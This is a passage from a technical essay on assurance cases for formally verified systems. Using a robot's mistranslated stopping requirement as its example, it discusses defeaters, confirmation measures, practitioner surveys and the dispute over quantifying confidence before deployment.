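None of these experiments reproduces the sign-off an engineer would rely on. The tasks were small: a game on a grid, a line about colored lights, or a short Python function. Real specifications are longer and interact with one another, which probably makes them harder to review. But Siu and colleagues' participants had to work out every plan a specification allowed on a particular map, which may be harder than comparing one formula with one sentence. They were also new to the task. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real robots.

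The participants had not written the requirements either. Whoever wrote the robot's requirement knows whether "stops" was meant to include staying stopped, and can reject a formula that someone else would have to accept. But the writer may also read the intended meaning into a formula that lacks it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

Participants also had little to lose. Siu and colleagues paid them $5, plus 67 cents for each correct answer and a bonus for the best score, and nobody was responsible for an accident if a bad specification got through. Accountability might make reviewers more careful, or more inclined to reject anything they don't understand, which would lower both approval rates. About half the specifications in the capture-the-flag and Python experiments were wrong. If only one in twenty were harmful and the rest were right, reviewers may come to expect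 that the next one will be right.

The same doubts apply wherever a guarantee depends on a person, including the people who vet policies for Amazon's service and the user who Sundarsingh and colleagues assume will always pick the right option. A team can reduce the uncertainty by mixing known mistranslations into the formulas its reviewers normally check, without telling them which, and counting how many they approve. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would have to catch about 40 planted errors in a row to support a detection rate of 93%. The planted errors would also have to be as hard to notice as the translator's own.

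## Assurance cases: treating a wrong specification as a defeater

A proof, a benchmark score and a reviewer's approval are different kinds of evidence, and someone has to decide whether together they justify putting the robot to work. Engineers in rail signaling, nuclear power, defense and several other industries set out the reasons for such a decision in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a stated property, usually safety. The possibility of a mistranslated formula is then one of the objections the engineers must answer or openly accept, which they can do even if nobody can estimate its probability.

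### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the robot stops within two steps of detecting an obstacle". Evidence is a record of something people did or observed, such as a test report or a proof log. An argument explains why some evidence establishes a claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. These components usually form a tree, with evidence at the bottom and a single claim at the top.

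In a deductive step, the smaller claims guarantee the larger one, while in an inductive step they only make it likely. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a framework of that name in which every step should be deductive if at all possible, so that doubts "have nowhere to hide". If the smaller claims don't guarantee the larger one, the engineer adds a "side claim" stating the missing condition, which also needs support.

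A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of the case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types by what they attack:

- A *rebutting* defeater attacks a claim directly. For example, a log shows the robot still rolling three steps after it detected a wall.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. For example, the proof log comes from a build program that reports success even when the prover has crashed, as IronFleet's did.
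- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the argument. For example, the proof is valid and the log is genuine, but the formula does not state the requirement, so the conclusion does not follow.

### A case for the robot

The robot's top claim is the end-to-end claim, and its main evidence is the proof. Three smaller claims connect them:

- *Proof.* Every run of the modeled controller satisfies the formula.
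- *Translation.* Every run that satisfies the formula also satisfies the requirement.
- *Model.* Every run of the real robot matches some run of the modeled controller.

If all three are true, every run of the real robot satisfies the requirement, so the step is deductive. (Whether two steps are soon enough is a separate matter, which needs its own claim.)

The translation claim is easy to leave out because verification tools produce no output for it. If the case omits the claim, a wrong formula undercuts the argument from the verified guarantee to the end-to-end claim, and nothing in the case prompts anyone to look for the fault. Once an engineer writes the claim down, the same fault rebuts it, and the claim visibly lacks evidence until someone supplies it. The claim states only that the formula implies the intended requirement, not the reverse, because a formula that is too strong leaves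 the argument intact.

This claim fits naturally into published assurance cases. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, organized around intent, correctness and innocuity. A proof is evidence of correctness, while a doubt about what the formula means seems to belong under intent. The paper's software converts the statements in a case into a logic program and looks for gaps and contradictions. It uses language models to extract the formal terms from the English text so that people don't have to enter them by hand, which means that the tool checking the case also depends on a machine translation.

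"The formula permits something the requirement forbids" is too broad to check all at once, so an engineer would break it into narrower doubts. Suppose the formula is the supposedly correct one from the start,

G (obstacle → (stopped ∨ X stopped ∨ X X stopped))

and the checks turn out like this:

| Doubt | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline is missing | Software tests a run in which the robot takes ten steps to stop | The formula forbids it: resolved |
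| The rule covers only the first step | Software tests a run in which the robot ignores an obstacle at step 5 | The formula forbids it: resolved |
| The deadline is one step too long | The requirement's writer judges a run in which the robot stops exactly two steps after detection | The writer accepts it: resolved |
| The robot may move off too soon | The writer judges a run in which the robot halts for one step, then hits the wall | The writer rejects it, but the formula permits it: confirmed |
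| The writer misjudged a run | A second person judges the same runs separately | They agree: reduced |
| The formula permits something nobody has considered | A tool damages the controller in 200 ways and reruns the proof | Every version that breaks the English rule fails: reduced |

The engineer has to fix the confirmed fault. One idea is to replace *stopped* with *stopped* W *clear*, where W is the weak "until". But that expression is already true at any step where the way is clear. If the sensor reported an obstacle at one step and a clear way at the next, the robot would never have to stop. A better repair is

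G (obstacle → (h ∨ X h ∨ X X h)), where h stands for stopped ∧ (stopped W clear)

The robot must stop within two steps and stay stopped until the way is clear. Since h includes *stopped*, the new formula forbids everything the old one forbade, and the results of the software checks still hold. But the proof does not cover the new formula, because a controller that satisfies the old one may violate it.

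Barrett and colleagues explain that an unresolved defeater in Assurance 2.0 leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim above it. If the defeater is a mistranslated formula, the case's top-level claim therefore remains unsupported until the engineer repairs the formula and proves it again.

Two doubts remain after the repair. The writer and the second judge may both have misjudged a run, as reviewers in the experiments often misjudged specifications. And no number of further examples can rule out a behavior that nobody has considered. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an "other doubts" entry to such a list to show readers that it may be incomplete.

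Someone then has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, which depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 requires this judgment but apparently gives no method for making it. Their own example was circular. It relied on monitoring because nobody could foresee new types of cyberattack, but resolving a doubt about the monitoring required assessing the risk of those same attacks. The robot's engineer has a similar problem with behavior nobody has thought of.

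### Counting resolved doubts

In eliminative argumentation, people gain confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and eliminating them one by one. The approach goes back to work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, including *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012). The remaining confidence can be expressed as a count of the doubts eliminated, so after the repair the robot's translation claim would stand at "4 of 6". Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, warn against reading such a count as an ordinary probability, so "4 of 6" does not mean 67% confidence.

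The count is easy to produce and shows that work remains. But it depends on how people divide the doubts. If the engineer split "the deadline is missing" into "there is no deadline" and "the deadline is far too long", the same check would resolve both, and the count would rise to 5 of 7 although nobody would have learned anything. A careful reviewer who added a new doubt would lower it to 4 of 7, even though the case would then reflect the doubts more accurately. The count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

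Researchers disagree about whether resolving a doubt should add confidence or only restore the confidence held before anyone raised it. Both views appear consistent with probability theory, depending on whether the initial estimate already included the doubt. Suppose the engineer's original 5% doubt consisted of 2% for a missing deadline, 1% for a missing "always" and 2% for everything else. If reliable checks rule out the first two errors, the remaining doubt is 2/97, or about 2.1%, so the engineer has gained confidence. Another engineer might have started with a 2% doubt because neither error had come to mind. Raising and resolving them would bring that engineer back to roughly 2%. The count of resolved doubts is "2 of 3" in both cases, even though only the first engineer gained confidence.

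### Weighing the evidence

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes confidence as having a positive side, a negative side and a residue of doubts, which no single measurement can capture. Engineers first make sure that the argument is logically sound, then ask whether the evidence for each claim is strong enough to treat the claim as true. After a deliberate search for defeaters, they record and assess any remaining doubts.

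To weigh evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which compare how well the evidence fits the claim with how well it fits the claim's opposite. A popular one comes from Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is zero if the evidence is equally likely either way, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim.

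Take the claim that the robot's formula is not harmful, and let the evidence be a reviewer's approval. If the robot's reviewer has the same approval rates as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, the measure is

(0.739 − 0.510) / (0.739 + 0.510) = 0.18

The same calculation works for other evidence about the translation:

| Evidence | Chance if the formula is right | Chance if it is harmful | Measure |
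|---|---|---|---|
| claimcheck finds no fault (Dafny figures, mostly planted faults) | 91.7% | 5.5% | 0.89 |
| A reviewer approves | 73.9% | 51.0% | 0.18 |
| The proof succeeds (the earlier illustrative figures) | 60% | 90% | −0.20 |

With these figures, "formally verified" is evidence for the proof claim but against the translation claim, so a case that cited it in support of both would be wrong about the second.

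The measure also shows why high confidence in a claim can be misleading. An engineer who is 96.5% confident after such an approval was already 95% confident before the review, so the approval added only 1.5 percentage points. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which engineers have validated a test oracle, the means by which they judge test results, against the previous version of a system. The requirements have since changed a little, and the validation does not show whether the oracle judges results correctly under the changed requirements. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby put the measure at zero.

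In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby advise against calculating these values and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high. This loses little, because the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure depends only on the ratio between the chance of seeing the evidence if the formula is right and the chance of seeing it if the formula is wrong. Anyone who knows both chances could apply Bayes' rule directly. In practice, the measure is useful for prompting people to ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the formula had been wrong.

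### Seven numbers for one claim

Barrett and colleagues tested the limits of quantification by applying Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case for an advanced AI system. The safety case argues that the system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The part they quantified claims that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. A side claim adds that no time passes between these stages.

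The calculation needs seven probabilities, three for how well the evidence supports the individual stages and four for side claims. Barrett and colleagues used two methods from Assurance 2.0. One multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the claims are independent. The other adds up the doubts, as in the robot's ledger, to get a lower bound on confidence. This bound does not depend on independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. With illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, and others for the side claims, multiplication gave a confidence of about 20%, and adding the doubts gave a lower bound of zero.

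They then worked backward from a target of 95%. If all seven probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 99.3% by either method. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures, especially for forecasts such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. A whole case is much larger. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial one with about 500 components. If a total doubt of 5% were divided equally among them, each would have a doubt of one in 10,000. Rushby hoped an assessor might reach that level of doubt about wrong formalization after thorough scrutiny.

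Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the inputs less subjective. They had fifty copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, play experts from various fields and estimate the chance that each of eight defeaters would prove true. The copies saw one another's answers and revised their own over up to five rounds. Seven of the eight averages fell between 62% and 73%, and over ten repetitions the results for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The estimates could be this consistent and still be inaccurate, because copies of one model can share a bias. The researchers tested the method on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and it was better calibrated than the human forecasts they compared it with. But those questions were about public events, and nobody knows the right answers for the defeaters.

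Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the two methods, no longer recommend either for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) explains that the resulting confidence falls as an argument grows and hardly depends on what the argument is. For example, suppose an automatic check alone would justify 95% confidence in the robot's formula, and a separate expert review alone would justify 90%. Multiplying these gives 85.5%, so adding the review appears to lower confidence. If the review can catch errors that the check misses, the two together should justify more than 95%. Their new method uses different formulas depending on how the smaller claims are related, such as whether they cover different situations or address the same one in different ways.

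### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build assurance cases about how they gain confidence in them. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, and worked in fields such as cars, aviation, defense and rail.

| Practice or opinion | Practitioners, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Had used peer or independent review | 19 |
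| Had used defeaters | 12 |
| Had used checklists | 9 |
| Had used a quantitative method on a real system | 2 |
| Had a negative opinion of quantitative methods | 13 |
| Had a positive opinion of quantitative methods | 1 |
| Had used confidence results in deciding whether to deploy a system | 6 |

One practitioner's organization had written several safety cases for successive releases of a product before it first searched systematically for defeaters. The search found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, roughly half of them hard to fix. But practitioners said they didn't know when to stop looking. The robot's engineer has the same difficulty, since the list of possible misreadings has no natural end.

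Their objections to numbers were mostly practical. Experts may be unable to turn what they know into a reliable probability, two assessors may choose very different values, and nobody can say whether 82% is enough to deploy a system. Some thought a number without a basis was worse than none, because managers would trust it. The study is better evidence of what people do than of whether the methods work, because its participants were a small, hand-picked group and none of the 13 critics was known to have used a quantitative method on a real system. Of the two people who had, one found it useful and the other's opinion was unclear.

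### The dispute over numbers

The most detailed criticism comes from NASA. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques and tried to make each produce an implausible result. They succeeded with nine. Two of the other three had no worked example, and the third had an unsuitable one.

In many of the failures, good evidence hid bad evidence. In one test, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers had dealt with one of them was almost worthless. The technique's score for the whole system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08. With another technique, they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, but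 confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

In one technique from the review, Denney, Pai and Habli calculated confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. With equal weights, very low confidence in the specification and very high confidence in the proof would average to medium. That is badly wrong for the robot's end-to-end claim, because a proof can't make up for a formula that permits what the requirement forbids.

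Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody has shown these uses of probability theory to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service, though they do not reject the theory itself. They want researchers to test whether different people get similar results, whether equally good arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether higher scores go with fewer accidents. They point out that repeatability alone is not enough, since a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

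One reply from defenders of numerical estimates is that the figures can be useful for comparison even if their absolute values mean little. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommended the earlier methods only for tasks such as comparing arguments or deciding where more work would help most. In the robot's ledger, the doubt about translation was 5% and the doubt about the sensor and motor signals was 1%. The translation would remain the larger doubt even if the first figure were double its true value and the second were half its true value. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three, the comparison would be unreliable too.

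Another reply is that a conservative bound cannot hide a weak claim. If the end-to-end claim needs every smaller claim to be true, confidence in it can't exceed confidence in the weakest of them. Adding up the doubts keeps the result within this limit, whereas averaging can exceed it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in a later version of their report on quantifying confidence, say that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, though they still put logical soundness and the search for defeaters ahead of any calculation.

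Some of the criticism also applies to the older sum of doubts. If an assessor routinely assigns a 1% doubt to each hazard, 21 hazards give a bound of 79% confidence. If the assessor describes 19 of them as a single hazard, three hazards remain and the bound rises to 97%. The bound is conservative about how doubts combine, but it can still be too high if someone underestimates a doubt or leaves one out.

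A third reply is that a verdict in words contains a hidden judgment about probability. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also give an example against using numbers. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had serious concerns about rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on calculated risks that were far too low.

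The hidden judgment is easy to work out when the stakes are known. Suppose an expert review of the robot's formula would cost $1,000 and a collision would cost $100,000. A manager who skips the review to save money is acting as if it had less than a 1% chance of preventing a collision. The manager can write down this threshold without estimating the true chance. Other people can then ask whether the evidence supports a chance below 1%, which is harder to do if the manager records only a verdict of "acceptable".

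### Deciding when nobody can measure the doubt

The engineer may still be unable to justify a figure for the chance that the formula is harmful. They can accept the doubt, add an independent safeguard, narrow the claim, or refuse to deploy the robot.

Accepting a residual doubt is easiest to justify when the possible harm is small. If the robot is light, slow and padded, a collision may be tolerable even if it is certain to happen, and the chance of a translation error no longer matters. Assurance 2.0 can support this decision because it includes assessing the severity of each residual doubt. A count of "4 of 6" is not enough, because it doesn't show what the two remaining doubts could lead to. When the harm is larger, a rough range of probabilities may be enough to decide. If every plausible estimate of the chance that the review would prevent a collision is between 2% and 10%, the manager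 should pay for the review, because the whole range is above the 1% threshold.

A safeguard can make the doubt less important even if no one has measured it. The two-channel theorem needs two probabilities, but a simpler bound needs only one. Suppose an engineer works directly from the English sentence to build the monitor that cuts power to the motors, and makes it a separate circuit. The robot can then break the two-step rule only if the circuit also fails, so the robot's failure rate is at most the circuit's, even if the formula is certainly wrong. If the circuit handled 3,000 representative obstacles without a failure, judged by the English requirement and with the controller's own braking switched off, the 3/n rule would support a limit of one failure per 1,000 obstacles. The bound does not cover an obstacle that the shared sensor fails to detect. A count of doubts does not reflect this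 protection unless someone adds the circuit to the assurance case, but even a rough calculation shows how much the circuit could help.

Narrowing the claim raises confidence in it but guarantees less. Many industries rate safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a team with 90% confidence that a system reaches level 3 might, with some more work, become 99% confident that it is better than level 2. For the robot, the engineer could limit the claim to a fenced area without people, or to ordinary driving if the doubt concerns a manual override. The narrowest claim is that the modeled controller satisfies the printed formula. That is almost certainly true, but anyone relying on it must work out whether the formula means what they need.

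Refusing to deploy is right when the harm could be severe and the team can neither resolve the doubt nor protect against it. The treatments of doubt differ most in this situation. A case with 99 of 100 doubts resolved looks nearly finished even if the last one is fatal, and a weighted average could hide that doubt completely. Assurance 2.0 blocks the top claim until the team has resolved the doubt or judged the residual risk negligible. Applying that rule takes judgment, because every case includes the possibility of something nobody has considered, and a team that never accepted this doubt could never deploy anything. Refusing the verified robot may also leave people relying on an older one that has less evidence behind it because nobody formalized its requirements.
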